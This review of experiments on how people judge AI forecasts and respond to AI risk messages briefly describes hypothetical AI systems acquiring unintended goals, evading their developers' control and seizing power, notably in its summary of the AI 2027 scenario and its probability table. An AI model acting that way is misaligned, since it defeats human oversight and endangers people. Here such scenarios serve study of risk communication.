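People may also have a sensible reason to hesitate over a result calculated from their own answers. A participant who sees that 50% growth leads to a factor of 600,000 may decide that 50% was too high, or that no growth rate lasts for 50 years. People often test an assumption by checking what follows from it. This doesn't explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees, but it means a listener who accepts a growth rate and then doubts the result isn't necessarily irrational.

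### Adding good or bad news to a prediction

Study 5 tested whether people believe a prediction less when it has a bad consequence. Meikle gave 639 Americans four predictions, either alone or with a good or bad consequence attached. Before rating each one, participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if it came true.

| Prediction | Good consequence | Bad consequence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2060, machines can do most tasks that humans can do today | People are free to pursue their passions | Mass unemployment |
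| By 2040, all cars on the road drive themselves | People can sleep, eat or watch films in their cars | Humans are no longer allowed to drive |
| By 2080, computers are far more capable than humans in every way | Computers can solve problems such as world hunger | Computers can govern humans |
| By 2080, robots have meaningful relationships with humans | Robots keep lonely people company | Robots partly replace human friends |

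Average agreement was 4.16 for the predictions alone, 4.15 when a good consequence was added and 3.66 when a bad one was added. The drop of about 0.4 standard deviations looks like motivated reasoning, but people could also be reasoning correctly about probability. A prediction with a consequence attached can't be more likely than the prediction alone, because both have to come true. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that machines will be able to do most tasks, and a 50% chance that this would cause mass unemployment. She should then give the combined statement a 30% chance, however she feels about unemployment.

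If this explanation were right, adding good consequences should also have lowered agreement, but it didn't. This is only a partial check, because the good and bad consequences weren't equally likely to follow. If every car drives itself, people can obviously sleep in them, so adding that makes the prediction only slightly less likely, while a ban on human driving requires a new law. But it is far from certain that automation will free people to pursue their passions, so the difference in plausibility may not explain the whole result.

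A better experiment would measure the two probabilities separately. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants about mass unemployment, then ask everyone only how likely machines are to be able to do most tasks. That answer shouldn't depend on whether the result is pleasant. If the people told about unemployment gave lower estimates, dislike would be a much better explanation than logic.

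### Does dislike make exponential growth bias worse?

In Study 6, Meikle tested whether people resist bad consequences even more when growth is fast. He told 909 Americans that computers would soon "help humans complete" or "replace humans in" 50,000 of the 125 million US jobs, and that this number would then grow each year by 50,000 jobs, 10% or 50%. Participants wrote for three minutes about the positive or negative consequences, then rated a claim that computers would help with, or replace people in, essentially all jobs by a stated year. In the positive version of the claim, people would be prosperous and have time for hobbies. In the negative version, they would be poor and lack that freedom.

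Participants agreed more with the positive version (4.09) than with the negative one (3.48). Again, the claims weren't equivalent, since a computer can help with a job without replacing the person who does it. Meikle looked for a wider gap between the two versions when growth was fast, but found no more widening than chance could explain.

Meikle suggests that his sample may have been too small. Exponential growth bias also had little chance to affect the answers, because participants read the final year instead of working it out. The year given for the fastest growth, 2055, was wrong, since growth of 50% a year from 50,000 jobs would cover all 125 million by 2038. But the dates hardly affected participants' answers anyway. Those who read 4516 agreed only 0.36 points more than those who read 2055. Participants may have been judging whether such a world was believable at all.

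There is no good evidence yet that people project a trend less accurately when they dislike where it leads. A speaker can treat misjudging a trend and resisting its implications as separate problems, and shouldn't expect a better graph to make an unwelcome conclusion easier to accept.

### Wishes can push in both directions

Meikle and Bonner returned to the question in *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), which reports two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas, people rejected the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. In one sample question, participants imagined that AI matches human intelligence in 20 years and said how positive they felt about that future. This is useful because Study 4 was based on an untested assumption that people dislike the idea of being overtaken.

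Meikle says motivated reasoning is most common when the facts are ambiguous. His example is a healthy man who doesn't want cancer and has never had it, so he guesses that his lifetime chance of getting it is 20% when it is 40%. Forecasts of AI decades ahead are even more ambiguous, so people's wishes can strongly affect what they predict.

But people wish for different things, so an engineer with shares in an AI company has a reason to expect rapid progress, while a critic of the industry has one to expect a stall. Some people also expect powerful AI even though they dislike the prospect. In Meikle's Study 2, the public expected human-level AI sooner than experts did, and about a third of the Swedes surveyed in 2024 expected superintelligent machines beyond human control.

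The gaps in Meikle's experiments ranged from 0.16 to 0.4 standard deviations, and reasonable doubt may account for part of them, so motivated reasoning is a plausible but modest influence on what the average person believes about AI. A speaker who treats it as the main reason for disagreement will misjudge many listeners.

### Imagining a future makes it seem likelier

If people neglect a possibility because they have never pictured it, describing it in detail should help. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely. In a second experiment with 93 students, those who imagined a good season for a champion college football team were more likely to predict that it would be invited to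 a major end-of-season game. Their predictions of the team's win-loss record didn't change, though, so the effect may not extend to every related belief. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it didn't strengthen the effect.

Other experiments found the same effect with more serious events. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes one in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why he might later have done something such as kill himself. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more likely. In another experiment, people who had been asked to explain a theory remained more confident in it a week later.

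Imagining an event can also change what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) mentions homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television and were later more likely to subscribe. But imagining an illness can make it seem either more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. A speaker who asks an audience to picture a superintelligent machine taking over may therefore make a takeover seem less likely, if most people can't picture it.

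The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, since an event comes to mind more easily once someone has imagined it. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of this research, Koehler gives a different account. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the evidence. As they do this, they look for evidence that fits and neglect the alternatives, so when they go back to asking whether it is true, the evidence they have gathered is one-sided.

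On either account, a person becomes more confident without learning anything new about the world. This improves her judgement only if her estimate was too low. Students who imagined Ford winning also became more confident that he would, although he went on to lose.

### What a detailed scenario adds

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to make readers picture advanced AI. Its forecasts have so far come true somewhat later than it described. It tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and the company's AI develops its own goals. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down and humans stay in charge.

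In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors hoped to reach a wide audience because a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, as the experiments on imagination would predict. Scott Alexander, whose essay on AI researchers' forecasts came up earlier, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

Writing a scenario can also expose gaps in an argument. The team tried for a while to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem takes much longer than a few months, but they couldn't find a realistic way for governments to give the company that much time. A general statement that "the world could slow down if it had to" would have hidden this difficulty.

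A scenario can also correct the tendency to neglect surprises, which Lifland illustrates with an example. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the most likely outcome will write "nothing extraordinary happened" every month. But over three years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. The story with no surprises is therefore less likely than a story with some, even though it describes the most likely outcome for each month. Lifland thinks his team should probably have included more surprises, but any particular surprise would have been easy for critics to mock.

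### How detail misleads

Detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer version of it. In the best-known example, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about Linda, a woman who cares about social justice. Many then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

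The table shows how this applies to an AI scenario. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the events in the rows above have happened.

| Event | Chance, given the events above | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates most AI research by 2030 | 40% | 40% |
| That AI has goals its developers didn't intend | 50% | 20% |
| The developers fail to stop it | 50% | 10% |
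| A foreign government has stolen a copy | 20% | 2% |
| The AI gains power through a treaty between two governments | 10% | 0.2% |

A reader who thinks this story could easily happen may give it a probability of 10% or more, when its probability is 0.2%. But the danger is greater than 0.2%, because the AI is already out of control by the third row, at 10%. The theft and the treaty make the story more vivid, but an uncontrolled AI could gain power without either. A speaker should say which details the danger depends on and which only make it easier to imagine.

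In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus multiplies probabilities this way to argue that the scenario is "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He supposes that it requires eight independent events, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion, which he considers far lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

Marcus is right that readers should ask for the probability of each step, and he says he assumed the steps were independent for simplicity. But his result depends almost entirely on that assumption. If AI became excellent at AI research, it would make several of the later steps much more likely by helping to bring them about. If the first step has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the steps before it have happened, the total is about 0.04%, ten million times Marcus's figure. That is still small, but it covers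 only one path to disaster.

One of the steps Marcus doubted was that AI agents would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. He expected them to remain demonstrations for years. By October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. When an early step in a chain comes true, the probability of the later steps has to rise.

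Readers can also mistake the date in a scenario for a firm prediction. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note "to prevent misunderstandings". At publication, 2027 was the most likely year in its forecasts, but the median forecasts were somewhat later. A year can be more likely than any other and still be unlikely. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and no other year more than 10%, still thinks there is an 85% chance that it won't be 2027.

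### Considering the opposite

People can weaken the effect of imagining one outcome by seriously imagining another. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting participants to consider the opposite possibility reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Telling people to be objective probably doesn't help much because they already think they are.

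Hirt and Markman asked people to explain either one possible outcome or two. Those who explained two were less biased, even when the two outcomes weren't opposites. Once people saw that a second explanation also made sense, they went on to consider others without being asked. The second outcome had to be plausible, because an implausible one gives people no reason to doubt the first.

It may also help to consider both sides before seeing any evidence. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment in which people looked at invented data on whether cautious or daring people make better firefighters. Some explained both possibilities in writing before they saw the data, while others saw the data first, then explained one possibility and then its opposite. The two methods reduced bias about equally, although people in the second group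 still leaned towards the explanation they had written first.

In experiments about employee theft at a burger chain, Litchfield and Fan found that writing several explanations made people more willing to wait and look for information. But it also made some people feel they had enough good explanations and didn't need more data. An audience given a neat set of three AI scenarios could react the same way and stop looking for evidence about which is most likely.

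The two endings of *AI 2027* are only a partial safeguard. Lifland says they included both partly to avoid seeming too confident about the bad one. But the endings share the same story up to the decision about whether to slow down, so someone who reads both has twice imagined superhuman AI arriving within a few years, but hasn't imagined it failing to arrive. The authors also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A speaker who uses *AI 2027* could ask her audience to write one paragraph in which AI progress stalls before 2030 and another in which it continues but people keep control. She could ask a listener who is sure that nothing will go wrong to write about how something might.

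### Separating what AI can do from what follows

A conditional forecast states what will happen if something else happens first. It lets people consider an implication without accepting the premise, and it shows where they disagree.

The largest recent example is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Its survey, run between October 2025 and February 2026, covered 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy ("AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Participants then forecast the US economy, both without assuming any scenario and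 assuming each one. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly economic growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance, and rapid progress 14%. Even when they assumed rapid progress, they expected growth of only about 3.5% two decades later, so their overall forecasts don't simply reflect doubt about AI progress, as a speaker might think.

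Convincing such an economist that AI will advance quickly would hardly change her forecast. Suppose she expects growth of 3.3% by 2029 if progress is rapid and 2.4% otherwise. If she sees a 14% chance of rapid progress, her overall forecast is about 2.5%. Raising that chance to 50% increases the forecast to only 2.85%. It would be more useful to discuss why she expects rapid progress to have a small effect. The participants' reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure.

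These forecasts also count against motivated reasoning as a general explanation for doubt. Faster growth is mostly good news, yet the economists expected much less of it than some AI researchers do. They also accepted some bad news, forecasting that if progress is rapid, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts as a group attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. They seem more inclined to expect moderate effects of every kind than to avoid unpleasant ones.

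Karger and colleagues conclude that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy comes mainly from disagreement about what very capable AI would do to it, and less from disagreement about how fast AI will advance. In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, the company's staff and the public differed over what AI would be able to do but seemed to share a view of how the labour market works. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic compared the typical views of two groups, while most of the disagreement Karger and colleagues found was between individuals in the same group.

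The Chicago design has a weakness, however. Its scenarios describe AI in 2030, but its long-run forecasts go up to 2050. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the method would count this as disagreement about economics. The sample is also small. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and used the answers of only 121.

If Koehler is right, asking people a conditional question that assumes rapid AI progress makes rapid progress seem more likely to them. A speaker should therefore first ask people how likely they think rapid progress is, and then ask what would follow if it happens and if it doesn't.

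Suppose a hospital manager thinks there is a 60% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to read scans as reliably as her radiologists. If it can, she sees a 30% chance that the hospital will halve its radiology staff, and if it can't, a 5% chance. Her answers imply an overall chance of 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%. If she had said 5% when asked directly for the overall chance, the speaker can show her the difference and ask which number she wants to change. She may remember that the law requires a doctor to sign every report, and lower the 30%. She may also find that her only reason to change a number is that she doesn't like the result.

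## Messages, talks and first-hand experience of AI

Most people who want others to take AI risk seriously publish an article, post a video or give a talk. In experiments, a warning about AI usually makes people rate it as a little more dangerous, at least when they are asked within a few minutes. Doing some work tasks with ChatGPT had the opposite effect. Larger shifts in opinion have followed real events, but the causes of those shifts are harder to identify.

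### Headlines about extinction

Some of the largest experiments tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three studies from 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

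The existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. That is about the rise you would see if one reader in four moved up one point. On a 1-to-10 scale, the rise in the third study was 0.31 points, a smaller share of the scale. Hoes and Gilardi couldn't rule out chance for that result after adjusting for the number of tests they ran.

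Reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a borderline result. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. Participants in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

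This answers only part of the complaint. Survey participants can raise their ratings of every danger at once, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects even if the public stays just as worried about them. The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which mixes two judgements, so a rise of 0.28 points doesn't show how much anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction changed.

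### Fear and hope

Whole articles can have a visible effect at the extremes. For her master's dissertation at Oxford, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from the dangers to the efforts.

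The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low". The frightening article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance.

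Johanna found that readers considered the frightening article less credible, and that people who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it. The hopeful article described possible solutions, so it may have persuaded readers with that information rather than with its tone. These two effects are hard to separate because there was only one article of each kind. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

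She advises communicators to decide whether they want to raise perceived risk as far as possible or to a certain level. If the aim is accuracy, they need to choose a level based on the evidence about AI. The experiment can't show whether the extra 7% who chose "extremely high" were right.

### Human-sounding language

Some critics think people misjudge AI because writers describe it as if it had a mind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think", and others that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including beliefs about losing control of AI,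 and the result for the remaining one was inconclusive.

The researchers also wanted to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, so they gave 97 of the participants a "Doomsday" packet instead. It contained excerpts from three articles about severe dangers, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers thought AI's effect on society was less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI, a concern closer to the existential danger than the other two.

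The Doomsday result is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment because Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers with their own earlier ones instead of with another group's. The questions about safety testing also changed between the two surveys, and the later ones may have led to less confident answers whatever people had read. Comparing the Doomsday readers with the other participants, who answered the same two surveys, would help show whether the new questions caused the drop in confidence. The change in views of AI's effect on society is more convincing because that question stayed the same.

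A speaker probably doesn't need to remove every "thinks" and "decides" from a talk to avoid misleading the audience, though Hou and colleagues couldn't test the effect of years of hearing such language. Explaining what AI is may matter more. The two most effective definitions in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to focus on it as something conscious.

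### Using AI at work

In the best experiment on first-hand experience of AI, trying it made people less worried about it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia ran the experiment in July 2023 and reported it in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024). They gave 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

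People in the ChatGPT group were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that AI products do more good than harm. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. Their fear of losing their own jobs did not change on average, but they were more supportive of government training for workers. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about people who might not.

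Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence that using ChatGPT changed their views. But the tasks mainly showed them that AI was useful. Getting help with an email teaches someone little about whether a much more capable system could escape human control, so their lower rating of the threat may not be more accurate. The experiment also used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which could not do a week of software work on its own.

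People may learn something different from watching AI do their job than from using it as an assistant. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as taxes on automation and regulation of AI, but not support for traditional redistribution. Watching these videos is closer to seeing a live demonstration than the ChatGPT tasks are, but the experiment still measured policy opinions rather than forecasts of what AI will do.

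*Can current AI match or outmatch professionals* describes a tool that would make such demonstrations easier by letting people look up how AI performs on realistic tasks from their own profession, using a benchmark called GDPval. The project's question is whether seeing these results makes people more supportive of measures such as planning for workforce changes. A professional association could test this by showing the tool to a random half of its members. It should also ask both halves what AI can do now and what it will be able to do in two years, because a demonstration could correct people's beliefs about current AI without changing what they expect of future AI.

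### Single arguments and expert opinion

A short argument changes few people's minds, and not always in the direction its author wants. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* polled about 570 people on the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and answered again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

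One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, though only two arguments did worse at raising estimates. Ratings of how compelling an argument is therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether it has changed someone's mind.

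In an earlier version of the poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. If an argument persuades people only when they haven't heard the objections, they will probably change their minds again when they do, so leaving the objections out may not persuade them for long. A reader of the results suggested answering each counterargument, which would give people a fuller picture and mean that the objection isn't the last thing they read.

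The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, even though advocates use it often. One likely reason is that the figure in it was lower than many participants' own estimates. Participants read that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but their own estimates, which also covered loss of power, started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who says 24% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower her estimate, to 14.5% if she gives both numbers equal weight. If the goal is accurate estimates, the argument may have worked well.

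The best-known expert message about AI risk is a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives in May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The result shows how many people share the view, but not whether learning that experts hold it persuades anyone. To test that, researchers would need to show all participants the statement and tell only a random half who signed it.

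Some people who disagreed said that AI would remain under human control or that it wasn't sophisticated enough to cause harm. Evidence about what AI systems can do and how they behave in tests would address these reasons, but a list of famous names doesn't.

### The Harvard talk

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

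The main question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% option to the 60–80% option, which looks like a much bigger change, but only because the options were 20 points wide. In fact, 61% of the participants chose the same option both times. The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

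| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The overall rise was too large to be luck, but part of it may be a demand effect (people giving the answers they think are wanted), even though the form was anonymous. A control group that attended a talk on another subject would have shown how much answers change when people answer the same question twice, though it would not have removed the demand effect. Another survey a month later would have shown whether the rise lasted.

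The newcomers may have shifted so much because they had the most to learn, or because they knew the fewest objections. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards people with more prior knowledge tended to give lower ones. If the experts were right, the talk made the newcomers less accurate. This is only a possibility, because there were ten self-described experts and two of them accounted for the whole decline. People also rated their familiarity after the event, so hearing Soares may have changed how much they thought they had known.

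It isn't clear that this audience needed to be more concerned. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, and their median estimate of the risk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The gap doesn't prove that the audience was wrong, because the researchers' question, unlike the audience's, did not assume unimpeded development, and the surveys were more than two years of AI progress apart. But because the audience was already so concerned, the event is weak evidence about how a sceptical audience would react.

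### Other before-and-after surveys

Two other uncontrolled studies reported more concern after people read or watched a warning. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys of 50 people each for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of these risks. The Dutch and American participants read a news article or watched a video, such as a CNN report featuring Stephen Hawking. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

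The surveys also counted how many participants ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction, or named it for the first time. This share ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the item. But the method counted anyone who moved AI down the list as unaffected. In AI Impacts' main poll, 20% of people's answers increased after the arguments and 15% decreased, so counting only increases would have missed the second group.

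Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. But only three of the ten items were videos, and each had its own speakers and arguments, so this result doesn't show that filming an article would make it more persuasive.

Noah Wilson ran a 100-person pilot in which participants spent about three minutes reading one of four texts about catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned. He didn't measure their concern beforehand, so the figure relies on participants judging how much they had changed, which makes a demand effect likely. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family.

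Wilson's effect size of 0.228 measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it doesn't support Wilson's conclusion that they had a moderate impact on concern. It would have been zero if all four had been equally persuasive, however much they changed people's minds. The differences were also small enough to be chance. A story about humans gradually losing control had the highest average and an explanation of how AI pursues goals had the lowest, so the story is worth testing again on more people.

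The average rises at Harvard and in the media surveys were about five times as large as those in AI Impacts' main poll. A talk or a video may persuade people better than a short text. But the audiences and questions also differed, so the gap can't show how much of the larger rises came from persuasion.

### Extinction, or jobs and children?

People who want the public to demand AI regulation disagree about whether to mention extinction at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners shouldn't lead with it, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. By contrast, people already worry about jobs and children.

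Researchers tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

This method ranks messages well, but it can't measure how much any of them changes people's beliefs. One theme has to come last even if all six are highly persuasive. With only three messages per theme, a single poor one can lower the average a lot. In the mental health theme, a line about AI being "a good therapist" until it made the user doubt reality lowered the score of an otherwise average theme. People can also find a message compelling without becoming more worried, as happened with AI Impacts' dummy argument.

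The psychological reasons are also less decisive than they look. Extinction headlines and Johanna's frightening article increased perceived risk, which should not have happened if people reliably dismissed reminders of death. Trippenbach and colleagues say that exponential growth bias makes scenarios like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. Yet these scenarios describe where the growth leads, so readers don't have to calculate it. If readers still don't believe a scenario, their difficulty is in accepting a projection rather than making one.

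Better evidence shows that concrete messages can change views on policy. Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read a political statement about AI and automation or to a control group. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to act. A pessimistic statement about jobs and working conditions raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and a statement covering both benefits and harms raised it by 4 points. But overall, political messages about AI made people less willing to sign a petition. The experiment didn't include a message about extinction, so it can't show whether concrete messages work better than extinction messages.

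Personal stories can also make a remote risk feel closer. Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or social relation. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this distance by having people write a story with an AI about how an event would affect their own lives. In one experiment, participants imagined that cuts to research training had left them waiting 14 months for a medical specialist, and in another, that a cyberattack had disabled satellites. The control groups either read an expert's story on the same issue or used the AI to write about something unrelated. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

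| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but clearly increased policy support only for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellite security because it is less politically divisive. They also measured support with more detailed questions in the satellite experiment, which may explain part of the difference. People who knew little about science funding changed their policy views more than people who knew a lot, so personal stories may work best before people have formed an opinion.

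Neither experiment was about AI risk, but a speaker could adapt the method by asking a nurse to describe a shift in 2030 when AI makes most of the decisions and nobody on the ward can overrule it. Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, regardless of how likely it really is. The speaker should therefore ask the nurse to estimate the scenario's likelihood before she describes it, and also have her write a second story in which the hospital keeps control.

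Much of the dispute is about aims. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people behind AI regulation, and jobs may be the better subject for that. But someone worried about her job may want retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would stop an AI from escaping control. A campaign about jobs could win a lot of support without changing what anyone believes about extinction.

Mobilising people can also conflict with informing them. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present-day harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, regardless of how common such cases are. They acknowledge that these stories can make people overestimate how common the harm is. A speaker who wants to inform her audience accurately can still tell such a story, but she should also say how often such cases happen, or that nobody knows.

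Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that a speaker doesn't have to choose between extinction and present harms, since reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Asking the audience which one they care about is more reliable than guessing from their age or sex. In Clearer Thinking's survey of 16 concerns about AI, demographic factors explained only 8% of the differences in how worried people were.

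### Releases, incidents and warnings

Opinions changed far more in the year around ChatGPT's release than in most of these experiments. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in 2023, after its release.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
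| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The same, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but all the officials lived through the same year, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with. GPT-4, several image generators and many public warnings also appeared in that period, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

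The officials became more negative about AI and keener on regulation after ChatGPT's release, while the British adults who used ChatGPT in July 2023 became more positive about AI and less keen on regulation. The results may differ because the officials had months of news and arguments about AI's possible effects on the country, whereas the British participants spent a short time finding out what ChatGPT could do for them. If so, a new model's effect on opinion depends partly on whether people mostly read about it or use it.

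The evidence on public warnings is mixed. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through an open letter calling for a pause, the experts' statement of May 2023 and an international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose amid news of suicides linked to chatbots. This supports the case for messages about concrete harms. But people who see a warning on the news don't need to search for it, and searches don't show what people believe.

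Surveys showed a change that search data did not. In a comment on Johanna's post, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory put public awareness of AI's existential risk at 7% in early 2023 and 12% by the middle of the year. Awareness remained low, but it rose during the months of the most prominent warnings. Those warnings came soon after ChatGPT's release, which may also have contributed to the rise.

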